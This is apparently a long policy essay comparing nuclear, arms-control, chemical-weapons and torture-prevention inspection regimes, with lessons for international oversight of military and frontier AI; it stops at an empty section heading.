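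The Senate approved the agreement in 1980. When the United States later signed an Additional Protocol, it kept the exclusion and extended it to any location or information associated with sensitive activities. The Senate agreed to that protocol in March 2004 but required the president to certify that rules for using the exclusion and for managed access would be ready in time. Officials also had to assess what inspectors might learn at vulnerable sites.

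Congress passed a law in 2006 to implement the protocol. It forbids the government to declare any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, and requires American officials to accompany inspectors. It also required the president to send the list of places to be declared to Congress 60 days before sending it to the IAEA, and to give Congress the same notice of later changes.

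The 60-day notice is a closer precedent for military AI than the atomic committee's 30-day rule because it concerns what foreign inspectors may see. Its weakness is that Congress wrote the law mainly to stop the government from revealing too much. If the Pentagon interpreted "national security significance" too broadly in order to hide an embarrassing project, the IAEA could not challenge it, and a committee would notice only if it asked about places missing from the list.

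### Counting warheads

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, gave inspectors close access to missiles, whereas safeguards keep inspectors away from weapons. The treaty came into force in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. Each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones, such as storage sites.

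Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, bombers and launchers. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base. Each missile had its own identification number. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose a missile to examine. The hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without studying their shape.

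Because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, a few inspections could deter a lot of cheating. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and thirty would have had about a 96 per cent chance.

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010 and required a yearly report on how the treaty was working. Members of Congress could also receive classified information about Russian forces, while the public saw mainly totals. In the report for 2022, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, and Congress received this report in time to discuss the violation.

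New START could do little when a party stopped complying. It had a joint commission for complaints but no outside body to judge them. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the pandemic stopped them, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States stopped sharing most of its data in response. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

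Nearly a decade of inspections is still impressive for two countries that were aiming these missiles at each other. They could check how many warheads a missile carried, which is sensitive military information, while hiding almost everything else about the weapon, although they had agreed on something that an inspector could count in an afternoon.

### Detection and enforcement

South Africa is probably the agency's greatest success. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had and eventually found no sign that any was missing. This reconstruction would have been very difficult without the government's help.

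North Korea cooperated less. In 1992, laboratory samples contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but governments could not agree on a penalty that would persuade North Korea to comply.

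Iran is the most serious current failure. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which if enriched further would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's yardstick. Inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the attacks, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), so the agency cannot meet its one-month goal for detecting a diversion there. The EU complained in June that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. After another war began in February 2026, inspections elsewhere in Iran stopped and only partly resumed, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2026).

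The EU insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligation to admit inspectors. But attacks on safeguarded sites discourage other countries from declaring their own. Brazil warned the review conference that treating such sites as legitimate targets would gravely weaken the logic of verification. A government asked to declare its military data centres would have the same worry, because its declaration would also give attackers a list of targets.

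Safeguards have worked best where a state wanted to prove its innocence. Inspectors could often establish that something was wrong even when a state did not want to cooperate, especially after the reforms that followed the Iraq case, but they depended on the Security Council to act on their findings.

### Why software is harder to account for

In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) of the NPSGlobal Foundation proposes adapting nuclear accounting to armed forces' AI. Each state would keep an inventory of the models in military use and their versions, suppliers, updates and logs. Argüello does not expect military AI to allow inspections as intrusive as nuclear ones, but argues that a state must list its models before it can govern them. This is good advice for a defence ministry, and a parliament could request the inventory now.

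An inventory of model weights would be much weaker evidence for an international monitor than a nuclear account. If someone takes uranium from a store, less remains there, and replacing it requires ore, a large plant and time. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy onto a drive while leaving the original unchanged, so the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock would still balance.

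Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the model file with the one the state had declared. A match would confirm that a particular server held the declared version, but a little extra training would change the fingerprint while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. The comparison would also not detect a copy on a server that the inspectors had never visited, which is the same problem nuclear inspectors had in Iraq.

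Paragraph 14 also relies on the material returning to safeguards. Fuel eventually leaves a submarine, and inspectors can measure it again. An army that had finished with an AI model could delete it in front of witnesses but keep another copy, and no instrument could prove that every copy was gone. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA tend to start with chips because inspectors can count them, but a count does not show what an army uses the chips for.

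## Chemical weapons inspections and national law

Chemical inspectors have long dealt with technology whose danger depends on its use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A state may make them for industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, in types and amounts that fit the purpose. Its army may also use a toxic rocket fuel, because the fuel's function doesn't depend on its toxicity. Unlike the AI laws and the nuclear agreements, the convention doesn't exclude defence, so inspectors can visit military sites as well as private plants.

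### Declarations and national authorities

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives it a technical secretariat that employs the inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 states that supervises them, and a yearly conference of all the members.

The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. Article VI requires a state to declare its relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of joining and every year after that (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*).

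Inspectors then visit declared plants to compare them with the paperwork. The secretariat uses software to choose Schedule 3 plants at random, weighing geographical balance and what it already knows about each site. Inspectors can make no more than 20 routine inspections a year in the United States at Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals. States also had to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both under the inspectors' supervision.

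The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, but private companies own most of the plants. Article VII therefore requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do. Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. According to a document on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, India's authority (NACWC) must continuously collect data from factories across the country. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the authority's guide for officials who escort inspectors, tells them to protect the factory's confidential information and to clear up any doubts the inspectors have.

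The American national authority is the State Department. Under the U.S. Code, it works with a group that includes the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the attorney general. Inspectors therefore have a single office to contact, but that office is part of the executive and represents the state being inspected. It is not a national overseer and cannot be expected to expose a secret weapons programme run by another department.

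### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine visits cover only what a state has declared. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of anything else. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, describes challenge inspections as a complement to the routine system. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls them the most significant aspect of the convention. Article IX allows them "anywhere without delay", including at a military base (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*).

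The accusing state must name the site and give its reasons. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. This makes an inspection harder to block than an inquiry under most treaties, where an accused state needs the support of only a few other states.

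The timetable for an undeclared site is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

- The host learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach the country.
- Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 24 hours, it must accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another that contains all of it.
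- Within 36 hours, it must bring the inspectors to the boundary, where they can watch the exits and take samples of air, soil and waste water.
- The two sides then have up to 72 hours to settle any disagreement about the boundary. If they fail, the host's version stands.
- The inspectors must be inside no later than 108 hours after they arrived in the country, and can stay for 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

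A host could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. Nerve agents leave traces in soil and concrete that are hard to remove in a week, but the delay would be much more useful to an army that wanted to delete computer logs.

### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they will see. The host may protect anything secret that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention's annex gives examples of what it can do:

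- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a building, instead of seeing all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

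The limit on sample analysis is the best designed of these measures. A full analysis might reveal a company's secret formula or the ingredients of a new explosive. If the instrument reports only matches with the convention's lists, inspectors learn whether a listed chemical is present and little else. Choosing buildings at random also protects secrets, but it makes inspectors more likely to miss a weapon. If they can enter five of twenty buildings and only one contains a weapon, they have a one in four chance of finding it, although the host cannot know in advance which buildings to clear.

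A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must also try to show that any object or building it has protected is not connected with the suspected breach. The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods and may not record information that is clearly irrelevant.

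Afterwards, the inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The host can ask the secretariat to remove unrelated secrets from the report, but the secretariat decides. The final version goes to every member state, so a government that covered up half the site would have to explain that to all of them. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. These rules are much better for inspectors than the paragraph 14 arrangements for submarines, under which a state can withdraw material from inspection for decades.

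### How Congress changed the bargain

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997. In October 1998 Congress passed an act to carry it out, which sets rules for inspections on American soil. Three of those rules changed what the country had agreed to, or at least how the agreement would work.

Before any inspection, the government must ask the owner or the person in charge of the premises for consent, which they may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government must get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, which the judge must promptly issue if the government shows, among other things, that the convention covers the plant and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant and must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.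 Once a judge has issued the warrant, anyone who wilfully blocks the inspectors is breaking the law.

The reason is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches and also covers business premises. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for Bill Barlow, an Idaho businessman who had turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector because the inspector had no warrant. The government could get a warrant by showing that it had picked his business under a neutral plan, even if it didn't suspect him of any particular violation. The OPCW's random selection of plants fits that description well. A challenge inspection starts from an accusation against a particular site, so it is closer to a police search, and Congress set the higher standard for it.

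The convention leaves room for a warrant requirement. A host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on searches and property, and the 108 hours give a judge time to act. But a judge might find no probable cause if the accuser's evidence were weak, or if it came from a spy whom the accuser refused to expose to an American court. The government would then have to offer the inspectors something else, such as samples from outside the fence. The judge also normally hears only the government, so an administration that wanted an inspection to fail could present the case badly.

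A warrant also protects only private owners. At a military base, the government is in charge and could consent to an inspection. It could also use the second of Congress's provisions, which lets the president refuse the inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. That one-sentence section doesn't require the president to give written reasons, notify Congress or persuade a judge.

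Arms control specialists have criticised this power since before the act passed, because the convention contains no right to turn inspectors away. A host may protect secrets at the site, but it may not keep everybody out or use national security to conceal a breach. The rules for managed access are in an annex, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* states that the annexes are as binding as the articles. The convention also bars members from attaching reservations to its articles when they join, so the act gives the United States an exemption that it could not have obtained by reservation. Washington would find it hard to object if Russia or Iran passed the same law.

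Defenders of the power can reply, probably correctly, that some military sites are so secret that even a covered machine would reveal something, and that any president would refuse an inspection that endangered one, whatever the law. But the statute lets a president who refuses claim to be applying the law, instead of having to break the treaty openly and take responsibility for it.

The remaining provision forbids sending samples collected during inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate had already demanded this as a condition of approving the treaty, mainly to protect companies' trade secrets. Inspectors can still analyse samples on site, and the United States has OPCW-approved laboratories. Critics again object that other states could copy the rule. If every state did, evidence against a government would never leave territory it controlled, and nobody would have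 much reason to trust a negative result.

The same act bars inspectors from seeing a company's prices, personnel files and research data "unless required by the Convention". This protects the company from unnecessary disclosure while letting the treaty prevail where it needs to. Congress could have been more careful with the sample rule and the president's veto, which have no such exception.

Like US law, Australia's chemical weapons law provides for warrants. It also provides for managed access (Australian Government, 2014).

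### The record

The convention's greatest achievement is the destruction of the declared stockpiles. India's national authority, NACWC, records that eight states have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they declared. The United States destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. Inspections of industry have also become routine, and inspectors have now completed more than three thousand. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone* describes a day on which they finished four in different parts of the world.

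No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although successive review conferences have told the OPCW's secretariat to stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). Governments have had reason to request one. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but Britain asked the OPCW only to identify the poison. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states put questions to Russia under a milder procedure that requires an answer within ten days.

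The most likely explanation is the risk to the accuser, which may have to reveal intelligence and invites a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can present their report as proof of innocence. If the Council thinks the request was abusive, it can also consider charging the accuser part of the cost. So the strongest inspection right in any major arms treaty has never been used, and no one knows how much cheating the threat of it has deterred. No president has therefore had to use the American veto against such an inspection.

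Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration. It joined the OPCW in 2013 under American and Russian pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It handed over its declared stock, but OPCW experts kept finding gaps and contradictions in its account. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again. The members still relied on special missions and repeated questions. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that they suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. The OPCW can do little more than that on its own. It can't expel a member, and stronger measures depend on governments or the UN Security Council, where Russia was protecting Syria.

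After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the extent of the deception became clearer. OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 places may have been involved in the old programme. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025, taken 19 samples and collected about 6,000 documents. In January 2026 Syria handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. At least two of the places may be sites that Syria should have declared, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript of a March briefing. Fighting in the region had put further visits on hold by then.

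OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November, Syria's state news agency announced that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration for a decade, but the revolution did more to resolve those doubts than any power in the convention.

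### Judges and legislators in the system

National courts can enforce the convention by jailing a chemist or fining a factory that lies on its forms, which the OPCW cannot do. Courts also decide how far the treaty applies to everyday conduct. American prosecutors used the 1998 act against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and letterbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe that Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault that caused a minor burn.

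The warrant rule is a good model for inspecting private property under an AI treaty, because it puts a judge between foreign inspectors and a company. An American data centre would almost certainly need the same protection. When the government has an interest in keeping inspectors out, the court should also hear from someone else, such as a security-cleared advocate.

The president's veto is a bad model, and not only for arms control, because Congress authorised it but has no part in decisions to use it. The act requires a yearly report on inspections, in classified and unclassified forms, covering matters such as the companies that report data and the number of inspections. But a committee that learned of a refusal months later could do little about it. If legislators think an exemption is necessary, they should have their diplomats negotiate it before the treaty is signed, so that the other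 parties can limit it or ask for something in return. An implementing law could then require the president to send a committee written reasons within days of any refusal, and the alternative evidence that the inspectors will receive.

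## Torture-prevention visits by paired national and international bodies

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a UN treaty that came into force in 2006, requires each member to create its own inspectorate for prisons and other places of detention, and to admit international inspectors. The national inspectorate must be free from the control of the people who run these places. The officials who escort chemical weapons inspectors are less independent, because they work for the government under inspection. National and international inspectors under the Protocol have similar powers and can talk to each other in private.

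The idea for these visits came from Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker who argued in the 1970s that outsiders should visit places of detention routinely, without waiting for a complaint. He thought guards would behave better if they knew an outsider might walk in. The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, obliges states to prevent torture, but its expert body, the Committee against Torture, relies mostly on governments' written reports.

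### What the inspectors can visit

The member states elect the international inspectors, 25 independent experts who form the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture. The national inspectorate, which the treaty calls a national preventive mechanism, can be a new institution, an ombudsman, a human rights commission or a group of existing bodies. The government must guarantee its independence and give it enough money. A state should set it up within a year of ratification but can postpone doing so for three years or more.

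Both bodies can enter any place under the state's control where people are, or may be, unable to leave freely. They choose the places themselves, read the records on detainees and interview people without guards present. The armed forces are not exempt, and the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *General comment No. 1 (2024) on article 4 of the Optional Protocol* (2024) includes military detention centres and the cells of state security services among the places inspectors have visited. It also covers private sites, because a government remains responsible for a prison it hires a company to run.

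Under Article 14, a government can object to a Subcommittee visit to a particular place only for urgent and compelling reasons, such as national defence, that temporarily prevent the visit. A commander could therefore turn inspectors away while a base was under attack, but could not keep a military prison closed for years because its work was secret. The American law on chemical inspections, by contrast, lets the president refuse a visit and sets no time limit on the refusal. The Optional Protocol also forbids reservations, so a state cannot exempt its army when it joins.

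In practice, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture rarely visits military facilities. According to its *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025), it visited more than 170 places in eight countries in 2024, including 58 prisons and 69 police stations but only one military facility. National bodies can visit more often. In Britain, the prisons inspectorate, which is part of the national mechanism, inspects the armed forces' detention centre in Colchester and publishes its findings.

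### How the treaty connects the two

Several articles link the national inspectors to the international ones:

- Articles 11 and 20 give the two bodies a right to direct contact, which can be confidential. The national body can send the Subcommittee information and meet it, and Article 12 requires the government to help.
- Article 11 also makes the Subcommittee train and advise national bodies, and tell governments how to strengthen them.
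- Article 16 makes the Subcommittee's visit reports confidential. They go to the government and, where relevant, to the national body. The Subcommittee publishes a report if the government asks, and may do so if the government has released part of it.
- Article 23 requires the government to publish and distribute the national body's annual report.
- Under Article 16, if a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the Subcommittee can ask the Committee against Torture to make a public statement or publish the visit report. The committee must first hear the government, and then decides by majority vote.

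Because the two bodies are in direct contact, neither has to rely on the government to learn about the other's work. If police turn national inspectors away from a station, the inspectors can suggest that the Subcommittee go there. After the Subcommittee leaves, the national inspectors can return within weeks to see whether anyone has repaired the cells. The Subcommittee also writes separate reports to national bodies and never asks them to publish these, so that both sides can discuss problems candidly.

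A government can release the main visit reports whenever it likes, so it cannot credibly blame the UN if its parliament has not seen them. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had sent governments 95 reports, of which 58 were public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). States that publish can apply for grants to carry out the recommendations, but the fund that provides them awarded only about $317,000 in 2024, which is too little to persuade a rich country to publish a report it wants to keep secret.

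A separate European committee against torture has a better rule, which lets governments agree to automatic publication of its reports before they know what the inspectors will find. In 2025 San Marino became the eighteenth country to do so, and Britain and Latvia followed in early 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

The national body's annual report gives legislators an independent account even if the government keeps the Subcommittee's findings secret. The report's value depends on what the national inspectors could see. In its general comment, the Subcommittee complains that governments restrict national bodies more than the Subcommittee itself, although the treaty gives both the same access. *Detained or Not Detained*, an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes how many states have used narrow definitions of detention to limit where their national inspectors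 can go. Foreign inspectors can therefore see more than the country's own overseer. The Subcommittee can at least notice the difference and press the government about it, because it hears from both sides.

Neither body can order a prison to release someone, change its rules or dismiss a guard. The authorities must consider and discuss the recommendations, but ministers, legislators and judges still make the decisions.

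### Members, money and missing inspectorates

The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Geneva campaign group that Gautier founded, counts 96 parties to the protocol, 79 designated national bodies, and another 11 states that have signed without ratifying. Bangladesh and Colombia are the newest parties. At the end of 2024, the Subcommittee listed 15 states as seriously late in creating a national body, some by more than a decade. Five countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, gained a national body in 2025.

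The Subcommittee planned eight visits for 2025 but made only four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, because the UN was short of cash. At four visits a year, it would need 24 years to visit every member state once. María Luisa Romero, who chairs the Subcommittee, said in remarks carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, that national bodies keep visiting prisons "even when the Subcommittee is unable to do so".

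This is a considerable advantage over a system with only international inspectors. Russia's withdrawal from the European convention on torture prevention left no independent outside body monitoring its prisons, according to the Council of Europe. A national inspectorate can in principle keep working after its government falls out with the UN, although a government that wanted to stop inspections could also cut the inspectorate's budget. In March 2026 the Subcommittee again urged states to make their national bodies independent and fund them properly (National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, *UN Subcommittee calls for independent, properly funded and effective national mechanisms*, 2026).

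### The visit to Australia

Four members of the Subcommittee arrived in Australia on 16 October 2022 for a twelve-day visit. Australia had ratified the protocol in 2017, but its state governments run most of the prisons, police stations and secure hospitals. New South Wales refused to let the inspectors into any of its places of detention, so in that state they could see only federal immigration centres. Queensland kept them out of closed psychiatric units and closed forensic units, which hold patients who have come through the criminal courts.

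The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Visit to Australia undertaken from 16 to 23 October 2022* (2023) describes other obstacles. The official list of places of detention had incorrect addresses and no figures on detainees. Some officials were hostile, and the inspectors thought that remarks by politicians and the press amounted to a "smear campaign". They suspended the visit after a week. In November they asked for assurances of full access by the end of January. Australia did not provide them, and the Subcommittee terminated the visit on 17 February 2023. Rwanda is the only other country where it has terminated a visit, according to the Australian National Preventive Mechanism's *NPM Joint statement* (2024).

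Article 29 applies the protocol to every part of a federal country, so the federal government could not excuse itself by blaming the states. Dawn's *UN panel terminates visit to Australia* (2023) reports that the Subcommittee's chair at the time, Suzanne Jabbour, praised the federal authorities' cooperation but saw "no alternative" to ending the visit. The Australian parliament could probably have overridden the states, since its power over external affairs lets it pass laws to carry out treaties. The Subcommittee recommended legislation to guarantee access across the country, and the federal government would have avoided much of the trouble by passing it before ratifying the protocol.

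Suspending a visit has worked better elsewhere. In May 2016 the Subcommittee broke off a visit to Ukraine because it could not enter places where it suspected the security service was holding people. Ukraine let the inspectors return that September to finish the visit. The Ukrainian government controlled the security service and was relying heavily on foreign support at the time. Ministers in New South Wales had less to fear from the UN's disapproval, and the refusal embarrassed the federal government more than the state ministers.

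The pairing helped more after the inspectors had left. The Subcommittee held a training workshop for Australia's national inspectors despite the suspension. In June 2023 it sent the government a confidential report on the places it had managed to visit, and in December Australia asked for the report to be published. The public could then read that people awaiting trial made up to 70 per cent of the inmates in some prisons, and that staff routinely used handcuffs and shackles, even on children. The government's reply, *Comments of Australia on the recommendations and observations addressed to it* (2024), also became public.

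In their own published response, Australia's national inspectors, the Australian National Preventive Mechanism, complained that the government had hardly mentioned their lack of money and risked giving a "misleadingly positive picture". They said that most of them had not started work under the protocol, and that the federal and state governments each thought another government should pay. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2023) also used the failed visit to criticise the country's fragmented protection of detainees. It is harder for a minister to accuse the country's own ombudsmen of not understanding the country than to accuse foreign inspectors of it.

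None of this forced New South Wales to open its prisons. When the national inspectors published their response, Australia's three most populous states, New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland, had not nominated a national inspectorate, although Queensland had passed a law on access for the Subcommittee in 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *OPCAT 20th Anniversary Joint Statement* lists nominations only for the federal government, two territories and the three other states. The Subcommittee still counts Australia among the five countries with a new national body in 2025, so the worldwide total of 79 overstates how many detainees such bodies protect.

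### Whether visits reduce torture

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tested this in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which compares 16 countries over the thirty years to 2014. With researchers in each country, they scored how common, widespread and severe torture was in each year. They looked for statistical links between these scores and dozens of laws and practices in four areas: detention procedures, prosecution of torturers, monitoring visits and complaints bodies.

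Detention procedures had the strongest link with lower levels of torture when police followed them. The most useful ones included telling families about an arrest, giving detainees prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor, and holding people only in official places. Prosecution had the next strongest link. Monitoring had a smaller but measurable effect, especially where inspectors could arrive unannounced and interview detainees in private. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect.

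The Association for the Prevention of Torture commissioned the study and had an interest in finding that visits work, but the modest result for monitoring suggests that this did not distort the findings much. A bigger problem is that a government that lets inspectors in may already have decided to stop torture, and a statistical comparison can't fully separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the visits. The protocol was also in force for only the last eight years of the period studied, so the study is better evidence about monitoring in general than about paired bodies. It supports visits as an addition to good procedures and prosecutions, but gives no reason to expect much from visits alone.

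### Prisons and military AI

Proposals for international oversight of AI usually borrow from nuclear safeguards or arms control treaties. No known AI source uses the Optional Protocol as a model, so critics have not challenged that comparison as they have the nuclear one.

Prison inspectors can see much of what they need for themselves. They can measure a cell, count the mattresses, look at bruises and ask twenty prisoners separately what happened on a particular night, so the prison's own register is only one source of evidence. The evidence about military AI is mostly records and code, which the army keeps. An inspector in an operations room would see officers looking at screens, but could not tell whether the officers had really checked the targets that the software proposed.

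Inspectors of military AI would also have more trouble finding witnesses. Prisoners have an obvious reason to tell inspectors about abuse, but an officer who has approved bad targets has reasons to keep quiet and is also bound by secrecy laws. The people harmed are in another country or dead.

Military AI also involves more sensitive secrets than prisons do. A government that hides overcrowded cells is usually avoiding embarrassment, but details of targeting software could help an enemy evade it, so armies would insist on some form of managed access. Governments can more easily tolerate confidential reports and visits many years apart when the subject is prisons, because one country's mistreatment of prisoners doesn't make another country less safe, whereas states worried about a rival's autonomous weapons would want answers much sooner.

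The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the protocol, although Britain, France, Germany and Turkey have. Governments that won't let UN inspectors into their prisons are unlikely to let them into a military AI unit. They could still create an independent national inspectorate, which requires no treaty and reveals nothing to a foreign government.

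## Proposals for an AI inspectorate and what it could measure

Two detailed plans for an international AI agency also start with national regulators, but they differ on whether foreign inspectors should ever visit a company. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes options ranging from governments reporting on their own compliance, to audits of national regulation, to inspections of large data centres. Both plans focus more on the companies that train frontier AI than on the armies that use it. A monitor of military AI would have to use their methods, which are much better at monitoring how AI is trained than how it is used.

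### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes starting with domestic rules. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would notify its government, and might later need approval. It would also have to protect the model from theft, report its large data centres and let outsiders test the model before release.

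An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and check that countries followed them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also promote peaceful uses, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. At first it would compare companies' published documents with their promises. It would later add remote monitoring and eventually audits of the largest data centres.

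A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would pressure governments to take part. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Finally, an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs.

Chips are a good source of pressure because a few companies in a handful of allied countries dominate their production, and a developer that cannot buy each new generation soon falls behind. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips were the most advanced AI chips, so the agreement would hardly affect ordinary electronics. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and annoy countries that failed the test, and he expects that China would probably stay outside the agency. China's absence would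 leave a serious gap in the monitoring of military AI, because the armies most worried about each other would not inspect each other.

The joint project would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but it would also put the strongest systems under the control of a few officials, the danger Davidson and his co-authors described in their paper on coups. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. That would depend on its founding agreement. Legislators in each country would oversee part of a joint venture, perhaps on foreign soil, and would need a clear right to summon its managers.

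### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. The organisation would check that each country's law met minimum standards and that its regulator could enforce them.

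Aviation oversight works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country falls short of the international standards.

Trager and colleagues suggest that, to be certified, a country should have to refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The penalty for breaking the agreement would then apply automatically, whereas governments usually have to gather support before they can punish a violation. A government that wanted to spare the offender would have to gather support for an exemption.

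Belfield's agency would examine firms and data centres, and might inspect them itself. Trager and colleagues leave inspections to national regulators, because an inspector who learns enough to judge whether a frontier model is safe may also learn how to build one. A small country without enough technical staff could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The aviation comparison is persuasive about incentives but less persuasive about enforcement, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped write a piece of software, whereas an airport official can see which country an aircraft comes from. Other countries would also hesitate to decertify the United States, because they would lose access to many of the best models. The United States currently has no federal licensing regulator to certify.

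Common standards are scarce elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI in their rules, but only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger. A certifier would have to negotiate most of a common standard before it could audit anyone.

Certification could still help domestic accountability. If the organisation published its audits, legislators would get an outside opinion of their own regulator without seeing any company's secrets. But the plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a national regulator could know exactly how a company had trained a model but have no right to ask what an army did with it. Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to take longer and hoped civilian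 oversight would be a testing ground for it.

### Five ways to check a declaration

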